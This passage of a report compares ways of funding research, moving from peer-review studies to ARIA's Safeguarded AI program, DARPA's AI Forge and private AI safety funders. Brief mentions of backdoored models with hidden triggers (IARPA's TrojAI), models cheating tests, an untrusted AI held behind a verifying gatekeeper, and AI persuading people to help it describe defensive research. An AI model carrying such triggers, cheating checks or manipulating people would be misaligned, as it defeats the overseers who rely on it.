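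This is a more direct comparison than the NSF evaluation, and it counts against the idea that staff judgment generally improves on a panel's. But the officials may not have been trying to predict careers. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a later study of NIH fellowships, notes that institutes also choose according to their current research priorities. An official who picks a weaker applicant in a neglected field may be doing the job well. Unlike DARPA's managers, NIH officials also don't design a program around the people they pick.

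### How well reviewers predict results

The largest test of peer review covers 137,215 NIH research grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH ranks each application against others reviewed by the same committee, from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). Grants with scores about 10 points worse had 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer papers. These differences remained after accounting for the applicant's earlier papers, grants and institution, so reviewers were not just rewarding well-known applicants.

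For a hits-based funder, the results for the most successful papers matter more. A score 10 points worse was associated with 22 percent fewer papers among the 0.1 percent most cited in their year. This counts against the claim that committees can't recognize exceptional work, but doesn't refute it, because the data include only grants that NIH funded, and the committees may have rejected some of the best ideas.

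Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained only about 1 percent of the variation in citations. A random grant from the more-cited half would have a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half only about 54 percent of the time. Seventeen percent of the grants with a perfect score of 0 produced no citations.

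The two analyses are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues also found that better scores were associated with more citations, about 10 per point, so a grant that scored 5 would get roughly 100 more citations on average than one that scored 15. But citations per grant had a standard deviation of 574 in the full data, so a difference of 100 is small compared with the variation from luck and everything else that reviewers can't foresee. Scores are therefore useful to an agency that makes thousands of grants, but they hardly help predict which of two good applications will do better.

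Leaving out the grants that reviewers liked least also makes reviewers look worse than they are. Fang and colleagues had a sensible reason to leave them out, since a funder with little money has to choose among strong applications. Both analyses suggest that the very best scores are somewhat informative. In the reanalysis, grants that scored 2 or better did clearly better than the rest.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20 percent of applications, and the agency could then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. *Research Funding*, which draws on their reanalysis, develops the case for such a lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for some of its grants.

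A lottery is an important comparison for anyone who wants to rely on individual grantmakers. If a panel of experts can barely rank good applications, there is no obvious reason one expert would do better without knowing something the panel doesn't. DARPA's managers might know more, because they spend months visiting researchers before they choose. A grantmaker who reads only the same applications as a panel lacks that advantage, and would still have to choose better than a lottery, which costs almost nothing to run.

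NIH's exceptions provide some evidence that officials can see what reviewers missed. About 1 percent of the grants in the full data had scores worse than 50, and officials must almost always have funded these out of order. These grants received more citations than their scores would suggest. This conflicts with the fellowship study, perhaps because NIH officials so rarely went that far down the list. Someone who overrules reviewers on one grant in a hundred can wait for a very strong reason, whereas the ARPA-E directors overruled the ranking about half the time. NIH officials make smaller exceptions more often. Fang and colleagues cite a government audit that found that 13 percent of the NIH research grants funded from 2003 to 2007 had scores worse than the normal cutoff.

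Exceptions can also be unfair. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* estimates that in one sample, officials funded about 119 applications with scores between 35 and 59 from white investigators and none from Black investigators. This doesn't prove that officials discriminated, because Black investigators submit only about 1.5 percent of all applications. If their share was the same in this score range, chance alone would produce a count of zero about one time in six. The estimate is still a reason for a funder to keep track of who benefits from exceptions, and so is the extra money that DARPA's managers gave to their former employers.

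### Novel proposals and divided reviewers

Critics of review panels usually argue that they penalize novel proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), using a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which gave 2,130 evaluations. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them.

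Evaluators gave higher scores to proposals with a little novelty and lower scores to the most novel ones. They were also harsher on proposals close to their own field, scoring the closest 1.1 points lower on a 10-point scale than the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more problems, and found no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests.

The study assigned evaluators at random, so its finding about specialists is strong. The finding about novelty is weaker because novelty cannot be randomly assigned to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that highly novel proposals might actually be worse on average. The competition also asked only for short statements of ideas, and longer proposals might have given evaluators more reason to trust unusual ideas.

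Even if the bias against novelty is real, it is not clearly a reason to prefer an individual to a committee. Each evaluator scored alone, so the bias was present before anyone averaged the scores. A funder who replaced the panel with one of its members would probably keep the bias and lose the other members' opinions. To avoid the bias, the funder would need to choose someone who likes unusual ideas more than most experts do, or tell whoever they choose to look for such ideas.

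One result does favor relying on a few specialists. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that rankings by the experts closest to a proposal were more meaningful than averages from larger, less expert groups, particularly among the best proposals. Using only the closest experts would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places in a ranking of 150. This supports choosing judges who know the field well, which a funder can do with or without a panel.

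Averaging a panel's scores also loses information about how much the reviewers disagreed. NIH's usual method treats a proposal with middling scores from everyone the same as one with both very high and very low scores, if their averages are equal. To see what scientists would do instead, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, showed 313 NIH-funded biomedical researchers sets of four real project descriptions, each with 30 invented reviewer scores, and had them rank the projects for funding.

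The scientists cared mostly about the average score, but they also liked some disagreement. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower for one extra point of variance, which measures how widely the scores are spread. Two of the invented sets of scores both averaged 6.3, but the more disputed one ranked at the 63rd percentile of the scientists' preferences and the less disputed one at the 44th. Scientists whose own work was close to the project liked disagreement more, while those furthest from it hardly cared about it.

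The scientists did not, however, favor projects that split the reviewers into two opposed camps. A very bad score also counted against a project about as much as a very good one counted for it, whereas ARPA-E's directors seem to have paid more attention to enthusiasm than to criticism. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists each chose four projects out of ten, then had to drop one because of an imaginary budget cut, and they tended to drop one that reviewers disagreed about. When the budget grew instead, they showed no particular interest in adding disputed projects.

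This experiment can't show whether disputed projects turn out better, because the scores were invented and nobody carried out the research. Its response rate was also only 9 percent. But it suggests a simple alternative to relying on an individual. A funder could keep its panel and add a small bonus for disagreement among reviewers, or use disagreement to break ties. Carson and colleagues estimate that following the preferences of the whole sample would change about 5 percent of funding decisions, and following those of the closest experts about 10 percent. Such a rule would make an agency slightly more willing to fund disputed projects without requiring it to find an exceptional grantmaker.

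### Who should set the agenda

The best evidence on agenda-setting comes from the US Air Force, which ran two kinds of competition for small companies at the same time. In conventional competitions, the Air Force described the technology it wanted, while in open ones, companies proposed whatever they thought the Air Force could use. The economist Sabrina Howell and colleagues compared companies that barely won with companies that barely lost, because the two groups should otherwise have been similar.

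Winning an open competition made a company more likely to attract venture capital and to sell its technology to the military later. Conventional competitions had neither effect on their winners, though they did help them win more awards from the same program. Open competitions drew younger companies that were newer to defense work, but Howell and colleagues found evidence that this difference did not fully explain the benefit of openness.

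This result is weaker evidence than it first appears against the DARPA model, in which the manager writes the call, because the Air Force's conventional topics were often much narrower than DARPA's. DARPA leaves the technical approach to the bidders, so its calls lie somewhere between the two kinds of competition. The Air Force study also measured the success of separate companies, so it can't show what happens when a problem needs several teams to build parts that fit together. A manager's agenda should help most with such problems.

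The NSF evaluation suggests that a research agenda may come from the funder and the researcher together. Wagner and Alexander found that the most successful exploratory grants tended to come out of discussions between a researcher and a knowledgeable manager, and that researchers often underestimated the importance of their own ideas. These findings agree with what Fuchs heard from DARPA's managers and grantees, though both accounts rely heavily on interviews with people who had benefited from the arrangement.

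The Air Force results are a good reason not to let an official specify a product in advance, but a much weaker reason to stop a well-informed manager from choosing the problem.

### Freedom after the award

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, manages its investigators in almost the opposite way to DARPA. It chooses promising biomedical scientists, pays them for at least five years and lets them decide what to work on. It tolerates early failure and usually gives scientists time to wind down their laboratories if it doesn't renew their funding. NIH grants are shorter and fund a specific plan, and scientists may struggle to renew them if their projects disappoint.

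In a 2011 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators, and compared how each group's work changed over time. After their appointments, the investigators produced an estimated 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent than they would have otherwise, and 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before. Both increases are what one would expect if freedom led them to take bigger risks.

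The science blog Nintil says the effect is so large that it may be too good to be true, and doubts that the model would work for many more scientists. Azoulay himself has said it isn't clear how well the model can scale. The institute looks for people whose careers are about to take off, and its reviewers may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. Its investigators also get money and prestige along with their freedom, and either could attract better students. The more than 30 Nobel laureates that IFP credits to the program are also weak evidence for the freedom itself, since an institute that picks leading biologists would employ many future winners anyway.

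The institute trusts the researchers it funds. It doesn't ask one grantmaker to pick them, and nobody there steers their work the way a DARPA manager would. This differs from Karnofsky's people-based approach, although people often sum up the research as "fund people, not projects", which makes the two sound alike. A foundation that took the study as its model would give its grantees longer and looser grants, and its program officers would have less to do after awarding them.

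The sharpest conflict in the evidence is between Goldstein and Kearney, who concluded from ARPA-E's records that close management lets a funder take more risks, and the Howard Hughes study, which suggests that leaving scientists alone does. Both findings may hold for the kind of research each studied. A biologist who drops one experiment to follow a surprising result may make a discovery, but if a team building the battery for an electric aircraft changes course, the other teams may be left with an aircraft that can't fly. No study has compared the two approaches on the same kind of work, so a funder has to judge whether its grantees' projects depend on one another.

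### Experiments on how funders decide

Funders could test many of these questions directly. In its response to a White House request for ideas in November 2025, IFP urged science agencies to let talented staff make funding decisions, and said DARPA, ARPA-E and NSF had done this successfully. But it admitted that there is more evidence about the problems of American science than about what would fix them.

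IFP proposes that NIH try "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer get a project funded over the others' objections. NIH would randomly choose which committees could use them, then compare how novel and influential the funded research was. Researchers would still set their own topics and run their own work, so the experiment would isolate the choice of projects and test individual judgment much more cleanly than comparing DARPA with NIH.

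A few experiments on how to choose projects have begun. Carson and colleagues mentioned in 2023 that Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were testing selection rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder. IFP reports that a British government unit set up in 2024 has already produced evidence on partly random awards, review of applicants by one another, and the consistency of reviewers. That list does not include a test of staff discretion, which would be easy to design. A staff member and a panel would choose separately from the same applications, and the funder would support some projects that only one of them had picked. These would include panel favorites that the staff member passed over, a kind of project that ARPA-E's directors never funded.

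## Government program managers in AI safety

Governments have copied DARPA several times, with mixed results. Congress created HSARPA, the Department of Homeland Security's version, in the 2002 law that set up the department. HSARPA never gained much control over its own budget, and a reorganization in 2006 left it with only a small part of the department's research money. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' version, has lasted better and has funded research close to AI safety, including TrojAI, a program to detect hidden triggers that make an AI model misbehave. ARPA-H, the health version, only began in 2022, and medical research takes so long that its results will be hard to judge for years.

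HSARPA's history suggests that hiring program managers does little good if their agency can't protect their budgets. But HSARPA and agencies like it mostly fund work outside AI safety, so we can learn little about the field from them. The closest test is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at ARIA, the UK agency that Bostrom and his co-authors had wanted to work on risks from AI. One person designed the program, and within about two years ARIA had dropped or replaced most of what he had planned beyond the basic tools.

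### What Dalrymple set out to do

David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. He spent years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy before he became a Programme Director at ARIA. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) covered the launch of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program on April 11, 2024. The program's funding was to last four years, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024).

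Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, started from a weakness in the usual ways of testing AI. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 10,000 questions, the tester can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 questions of that kind would produce one, but she has learned very little about kinds of questions she didn't think of. Skilled people who try to provoke dangerous behavior have the same problem, because they can't try everything.

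Dalrymple wanted a mathematical guarantee that covers every situation within a wide, precisely described range. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper on which he was the lead author, describes the three things this requires. Take an AI system that decides which power stations to run:

- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. Here it would cover demand, weather, power lines and the ways they fail.
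- **A safety specification** says which effects are acceptable. For example, it might require that P(the AI's decisions harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) ≤ p, where p is a very small probability.
- **A verifier** checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

Such a proof may be extremely hard to find but can be easy to check, so a powerful, untrusted AI can search for it and a small, trusted program can check it. If the proof fails for some decision, a simpler backup system can take over. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

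The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the equations leave out a certain kind of storm, the proof still holds in the model, but that storm may cause a blackout. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, and software to monitor for signs that they no longer matched reality.

He acknowledged that most people considered such guarantees either impossible or too slow and costly to be worthwhile. He divided the program into three technical areas, each meant to answer one objection.

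The first area, which he called scaffolding, was for people who think nobody can define safety in the real world precisely enough. Its researchers would create a common language for world models and specifications, and write software to store them and check proofs. ARIA (2025) set aside £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software and its interfaces, with a decision after a year on whether to continue. Social scientists would work out how the people affected should agree on acceptable risks.

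The second area, machine learning, addressed the objection that a provably safe AI system could not compete with an ordinary one. A single organization would adapt leading AI models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers that were easy to verify.

The third area addressed the objection that companies would use ordinary AI anyway. Teams would apply the tools to problems such as running electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials, and at least one application would go into real use. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists an initial £5.4 million for the first phase of this work. Nine teams were taking part by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

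Dalrymple aimed for much more than safer power grids. He used a simplified game-theoretic model in which rivals could rationally agree to restrict superhuman AI to systems with guarantees if the safe route took less than about 15 years and delivered more than 5 percent of unrestricted AI's economic value along the way. He thought people expected it to take 30 years and deliver 3 percent, and that a convincing demonstration would change those expectations and therefore the politics.

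He published the plan in February 2024, asked for comments, and changed parts of it. For example, he brought in the applications teams earlier so that the other researchers would know what users needed. But the plan still depended on one person's forecasts about how fast AI would improve, who would have access to it, and what rival powers might agree to.

### The cancelled £18 million award

The largest single award in the plan was for the machine learning area, and ARIA opened the competition for it on June 25, 2025. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set unusually strict conditions. The winner had to be a nonprofit based in the UK, with world-class computer security and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity. Applicants had to submit a proposal of up to 50 pages and show that other funders had promised at least £3.6 million if ARIA chose them. ARIA had already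 paid some teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, but anyone eligible could apply by October 1.

ARIA never made the award. It announced that it had abandoned the competition in an interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on November 28. ARIA had probably made the decision about two months earlier, since Dalrymple remembers that applications were about to close at the time.

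By his own account, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, that they would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that they could stop so late. He quickly agreed, and Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, approved the decision on a call.

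Dalrymple supplied the judgment about the technology, but one of ARIA's leaders suggested acting on it. In the best-documented DARPA failures, someone other than the person in charge ended the work too. The difference is that Dalrymple agreed at once, and the decision apparently took two conversations.

His reason was that AI had improved much faster than he expected when he designed the program. Each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, also showed this faster progress. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities he needed without ARIA's help, so it no longer made sense to him to pay a new organization £18 million to develop them over two years.

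He had clearly thought about this risk before. In the call, ARIA asked applicants to predict how their results would compare with what general AI progress would bring anyway, and how they would use AI to speed up their own research. One can fairly ask why ARIA opened the competition in June if the answer would be so discouraging by October. Some of the burden fell on applicants, who had to devise a board structure and a security plan, and secure conditional promises of money, for an organization that might never exist.

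ARIA kept the £18 million, about 31 percent of the program's budget, and moved it to the tools. Dalrymple wanted to make them useful for many more things, including checking ordinary software and hardware. He hoped AI companies would also use them as training material. A proof checker is hard for a model to cheat because a proof has to cover every case, not just the few in a set of tests.

In early 2026, ARIA dropped the next phase of applications as well. It let the nine existing teams finish their work and considered extending a few of them, but it cancelled the planned competition to turn their models into working systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the plan changed because cybersecurity had become more urgent and AI companies had released powerful models to the public.

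The second reason is more damaging to the original plan. Dalrymple had imagined a secure facility where the most powerful AI would stay locked up and produce narrower systems with guarantees. This arrangement would have appealed to a grid operator with no other access to AI that powerful. If anyone can buy access to a powerful general-purpose model, fewer customers need the facility's systems, and locking up one copy does much less to reduce the danger.

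### Ammann's program

Dalrymple then decided to become the program's technical advisor, and Ammann took over as Programme Director. ARIA doesn't explain why he changed roles. According to *Nora Ammann*, a profile published by the AI safety training program MATS, she had previously co-founded and led the research organization Principles of Intelligence. She had worked on Safeguarded AI since before it began, and ARIA says she had effectively been running it alongside Dalrymple. As of late November 2026, she was still its director.

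This was a better handover than most at Strategic Computing, where new leaders kept arriving with different ideas about what the program was for. Ammann already knew the researchers and the reasons for earlier decisions, and the contracts for the tools did not change. She was less free than a newcomer to cut the original program because she had helped run it, but the biggest cuts came before or around the time she took over.

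In May 2026, Ammann set out the program's new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The program would now try to make society harder to damage with AI, beginning with the software society runs on. Her reasons were AI's speed and the reduced chance of a timely international agreement to use AI only behind gatekeepers.

Formal verification is a method of proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Programmers normally test software on some inputs and hope it handles the rest correctly. DARPA showed in the 2010s that verification could work on real machines. In its HACMS program, teams of friendly hackers repeatedly attacked a helicopter running verified software, and the verified parts withstood the attacks. Kathleen Fisher led HACMS and is now ARIA's chief executive.

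Verification is still rare because the proofs take so much work, and the work grows quickly with the size of the program. Ammann thinks AI can remove this obstacle, and needs to, because AI now writes code much faster than people can check it. She cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, which might have taken a human engineer two to 17 weeks.

Her plan has two areas, tools and applications. The tools still include a common mathematical language, whose most ambitious form she compares to the theory behind modern databases. Researchers are also designing a database that many AI agents can write to at once and that accepts a claim only if its proof checks out. Others are working on ways for people to examine the specifications, because a proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong. For example, if a specification says that a banking program must never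 lose a transaction but not that it must never repeat one, a verified program could still charge customers twice.

On May 20, 2026, ARIA opened a competition for cybersecurity projects in which some teams build verified software and others try to break it. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each building team. The teams work in eight-week sprints. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay written from inside ARIA, explains that the sprints let teams keep adjusting their ambitions as AI improves. By late November, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

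ARIA is still accepting proposals from more teams for *Safeguarded AI*. It now tells applicants on the programme's funding page that it may make no awards in a given round and may pause the call or close it early, which is useful to know after what happened in 2025.

Most of what the program has produced so far is theory, models and prototypes, and little of it is usable outside the program yet. At least seven of its theory projects had closed by September 2026 and at least 11 were still active, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of those supply chains, and is now testing its tools with companies. ARIA says it is still building and testing the main toolkit. The program ends in late 2027, so the cybersecurity teams have little more than a year left.

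### A fast correction or a bad forecast

What happened at ARIA can reasonably be read in two ways. One is that a manager with real authority saw that his plan was out of date and changed it before the agency had spent the money. The other is that ARIA bet £59 million largely on one person's view of the future, and the future turned out differently within two years.

Dalrymple changed course impressively fast, stopping before ARIA had paid anyone to do the main work. Joshua Elliott, by contrast, dropped his language software at DARPA only after years of paying for it. A funder that followed reviewers' scores might well have made the £18 million award, since reviewers usually judge which application is best, not whether the competition is still a good idea.

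But Dalrymple already expected to reject every applicant, so the normal process would most likely have reached the same decision by the end of the year and saved the £18 million anyway. Stopping early mainly saved reviewers and applicants time. The freedom to choose nobody, and a manager willing to use it, protected the money. A committee could also have that freedom if its rules allowed it.

The original forecasts are harder to defend. Dalrymple expected that specialized training would be necessary, that the most dangerous AI might stay out of public hands, and that a successful demonstration could persuade rivals to cooperate. ARIA has abandoned the first two forecasts and no longer counts on the third coming true in time. The program could survive these changes only because its tools turned out to be useful for something else.

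A panel might have spread the £59 million over several unrelated approaches to safety, so that no single forecast mattered so much. Its forecasts would not necessarily have been better, since many experts were surprised by how fast AI improved in those years. Dalrymple's approach required concentrating the money on connected work, because a proof language is of little use without AI that can find proofs, and neither is much use if nobody applies them. The ARPA model is supposed to be good at this kind of problem, but these connections also mean that one wrong assumption can affect every part of the program.

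The reasoning that ended the machine learning award could also apply to the tools. If AI companies will develop models that write proofs without ARIA's help, perhaps they or their customers will build the databases and languages too. ARIA says it only runs programs that are unlikely to succeed without it. Ammann's best answer is probably that companies have less reason to build shared, open tools that everyone can inspect. But she acknowledges that the program rests on bets about "a moving target", and she has not yet worked out who will maintain the tools after 2027.

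The program may also have moved away from its original purpose, which was to make powerful AI itself safe to use and to persuade the world to use it only that way. Secure software would help if a dangerous AI tried to break into a hospital or a power station, but it would do little about an AI that persuades people to help it, or one whose owners use it to seize power. A donor who had given £59 million for the original purpose might not have wanted to fund secure software. A manager who is free to follow the evidence is also free to move away from the original goal, so someone above the manager has to decide when the program has moved too far.

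ARIA seems to have corrected a large mistake cheaply, but it has not yet shown that the new plan is better than other uses of the money. Almost all of the evidence comes from ARIA and the people who run the program. The law that created the agency exempts it from freedom of information requests, and nobody outside it seems to have published a detailed assessment of the change. Dalrymple's account of the canceled competition is unusually candid, but he gave it in an interview that ARIA published to explain its decision.

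### DARPA's AI Forge

DARPA has now started an AI safety program of its own, and it doesn't rely on a single manager to choose the research. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced the program on June 1, 2026. DARPA developed it with NSF, and works closely on it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute. It covers three subjects:

- interpretability, or making the behavior of AI systems understandable to the people who use them;
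- control, which includes finding strong evidence that a system will stay within set limits, and keeping people in charge of more capable systems in the future;
- adversarial robustness, or making AI keep working properly when someone deliberately attacks it.

The leading AI companies do a good deal of research on all three of these problems, so DARPA (2026) is only partly right in arguing that companies neglect them because solving them brings no immediate profit. But companies have less reason to study how a model behaves on old military equipment, or under an attack that an enemy has had months to prepare.

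Matthew Marge manages the program, but he did not write its agenda the way Dalrymple wrote his. DARPA brought together leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, who agreed on 15 research challenges. They will review the list every six months. Regular reviews would have been useful at ARIA, where the original assumptions stayed in place for about a year and a half before anyone acted on their failure.

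A forum of universities, companies and government representatives will then choose, fund and manage the projects. A nonprofit will run the forum. According to GovSignals, which hosts the forum's website, this is Riverside Research. The nonprofit will publish each call and pass the universities' submissions to a Governing Council, which will decide who presents at a "Pitch Day". Projects will last up to a year, with budgets from $750,000 to $3 million or more.

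This looks more like a committee than like the DARPA of Licklider or even of Jackel, probably because DARPA needs things it doesn't own. University researchers can't study the most powerful models without access to them and a lot of computing power, and companies are more likely to provide both if they have a say in the research. NSF also has its own money and ways of choosing projects. A lone manager would find it hard to satisfy all these groups.

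An obvious weakness of the arrangement is that companies may help choose research on the safety of their own products. DARPA tells them that joining will improve their standing in national security and give them access to leading university researchers. If their representatives sit on the Governing Council, they might prefer a project that makes their models more reliable over one that might show the models are unfit for military use. A single DARPA manager with no ties to the companies would have less reason to favor the first project.

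It is too early to tell how well AI Forge works. Nearly 130 universities and other institutions responded when DARPA asked who was interested. In late August 2026, the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results. Safeguarded AI had begun funding researchers by a similar point after its launch, though it didn't first have to set up a forum with so many partners.

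Some alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have welcomed DARPA's interest. The people who shared the AI Forge announcement on an AI safety forum called it a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. A sharper argument took place on the same forum earlier in 2026, about a much smaller DARPA-funded project called AICRAFT. AICRAFT offered each of six researchers a team of engineers for two weeks to test a risky idea, and asked for only about four hours of the researcher's own time.

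One reader objected that militaries are close to the worst possible users of AI, and that aligning a weapon with its owner's wishes makes it more dangerous to everyone else. The reader also thought recent American military actions made it wrong to recruit for DARPA on a safety forum. Another reader replied that AICRAFT funds basic research, much as NSF does, and that the military will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, so refusing would only make those systems less reliable. We can't judge from a few comments how common either opinion is.

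The reply is reasonable for AICRAFT, since its applicants proposed their own ideas. It's a weaker defense of AI Forge, because military and intelligence officials helped decide which problems the researchers should solve. Work on interpretability may help everyone, but research that makes AI dependable enough for combat could lead the military to use it in more weapons. A researcher could sensibly accept money for the first kind of work and refuse it for the second, though it may be hard to tell in advance which kind a project will be.

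Other readers asked who would judge the AICRAFT proposals, what those judges believed about alignment, and who would own the results. AE Studio, the company running the project, replied that it would judge the proposals itself and then recommend the most promising work to DARPA for another three months of funding. So DARPA pays for both AICRAFT and AI Forge, but its program managers don't make the first choice of which alignment researchers to fund in either one.

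## How philanthropic AI safety funders differ from DARPA

ARIA put one person in charge of a whole research program. Private AI safety funders also rely heavily on individual judgment, but mostly to choose grantees. They usually leave grantees alone after awarding the money, whereas a DARPA program manager does much of the work after that point.

### How the main funders decide

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. It committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its staff usually look for grantees themselves instead of waiting for applications.

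Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes what normally happens after a staff member finds a potential grantee. That staff member, called the investigator, often writes a short note first so that senior colleagues can raise doubts early. The investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The investigator then makes a written case for the grant, and a manager and senior leaders usually decide within two weeks. Some senior staff can also spend a small pool of money without this approval. A separate funding body does the legal checks, but more than 99.5 percent of the grants that Coefficient Giving's leaders approve go ahead.

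Coefficient Giving has recently sped up its grant approvals. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. This approval process resembles the way DARPA chooses teams, where the program manager recommends and an office director decides. But by that point a DARPA manager has already had to defend the whole program to the agency's director, and Coefficient Giving's published process has no such step.

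The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, giving just under $35 million in more than 820 grants between 2017 and August 2026, when its managers decided to close it. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head, Caleb Parikh, explains that the fund relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organizations. He thinks full-time grantmakers rarely know any area deeply enough to back a good idea that others overlook. DARPA deals with the same problem by employing experts full-time for a few years and then sending them back to their fields.

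Parikh also found that many of the grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals and companies, created the most legal risk for the charity that hosted the fund. Over time, this risk limited which grants he was willing to consider, even though the fund was built around individual judgment.

The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head and takes applications from anyone. EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to be below $150,000. Parikh did not want the new team to inherit the old name, because he thought the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. If he is right, a fund's past successes are weak evidence of how well its next grantmaker will do. DARPA has kept its reputation even though it replaces its managers every few years. Its procedures may matter more than its admirers think, or its reputation may simply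 be a poor guide to its current staff.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, in 2026, also for Dustin Moskovitz. It invites a new group of "Recommenders" for each round, and had twelve in the main round of 2026. Each Recommender ranks projects by how much good the next dollar would do. The funders then decide how much of their money to allocate by each Recommender's ranking. A project can therefore get money if one trusted Recommender ranks it highly, even if the others dislike it.

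The fund also has about 40 "Speculators" chosen by Tallinn or an adviser, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026). They make fast grants on their own judgment. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts each Speculator's budget at $400,000 to $500,000.

Under this system, the fund recommended $63 million in the 2026 main round, after expecting to recommend $14 million to $28 million. About half of the total was for a track on freedom, which it had expected to give $2 million to $4 million. The head of the company that runs the process acknowledged that it had caused confusion and delays, and that some projects the evaluators recommended did not go through.

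Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026, offers a similar process to any large donor and expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. Its evaluators earn 2 percent of the money donors give on their advice, which rewards them for persuading donors whether or not the grants turn out well.

Manifund's regrantors have the most freedom but the least money. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totaling $5.1 million. Manifund publishes the regrantors' reasons for each grant. Many of its 2025 regrantors had received regrants themselves.

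The OpenAI Foundation, a large new funder, may turn out to be more like DARPA. It is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and it expects to invest at least $1 billion across all its programs over a year, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Head of Grant Operations*. It has hired Dan Wattendorf, the former DARPA manager who worked on mRNA vaccines, to lead its work on biological threats. OpenAI Foundation's *Program Director, Formal Methods*, a job advertisement, describes a "general manager for a fast-moving R&D initiative" who would set the strategy and help coordinate universities and companies. That is much closer to a program manager's job than an ordinary grantmaker's. But the advertisement had come down by November 2026, and the foundation had still not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

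### The comparison with DARPA

| Feature | DARPA | Private AI safety funders |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tenure | Two years, with a possible extension to four | No fixed term advertised for foundation staff; the Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its Recommenders every round |
| Technical background | Experts from universities, companies and laboratories | Mixed: current and former AI researchers, heads of organizations, policy specialists and writers |
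| Who approves | The agency's director approves the program; an office director approves the teams | One other person at Coefficient Giving; the donors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund; regrantors decide independently |
| Who sets the topic | The program manager | Often the staff at Coefficient Giving; mostly the applicants at the smaller funds |
| Control after the award | Quarterly reports, milestones, and power to change or end the work | At Coefficient Giving, usually a check-in every six months and a decision on renewal |
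| A waiting user | The armed services, though they often need persuading | AI companies and governments, which can ignore the results |
| Outside accountability | Congress, an inspector general and public records requests | Donors, voluntary publication and independent charity evaluators |
| Share of the field's money | A small part of US military research spending | Coefficient Giving has about 54 percent of expected giving in 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about 3 percent, and Manifund less than 1 percent |

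The shares in the last row come from Manifund's estimates for 13 funders, which add up to about $1.85 billion and count some money twice. The shares are rough, but the funders clearly differ greatly in size. An AI safety group that Coefficient Giving turns down loses its chance at more than half of this money. A blind spot there does more damage than the same blind spot in a regrantor with $100,000, because other funders can easily support what the regrantor overlooks. This is a reason to give individuals the most freedom at small funders, at least for grants that can't do much harm.

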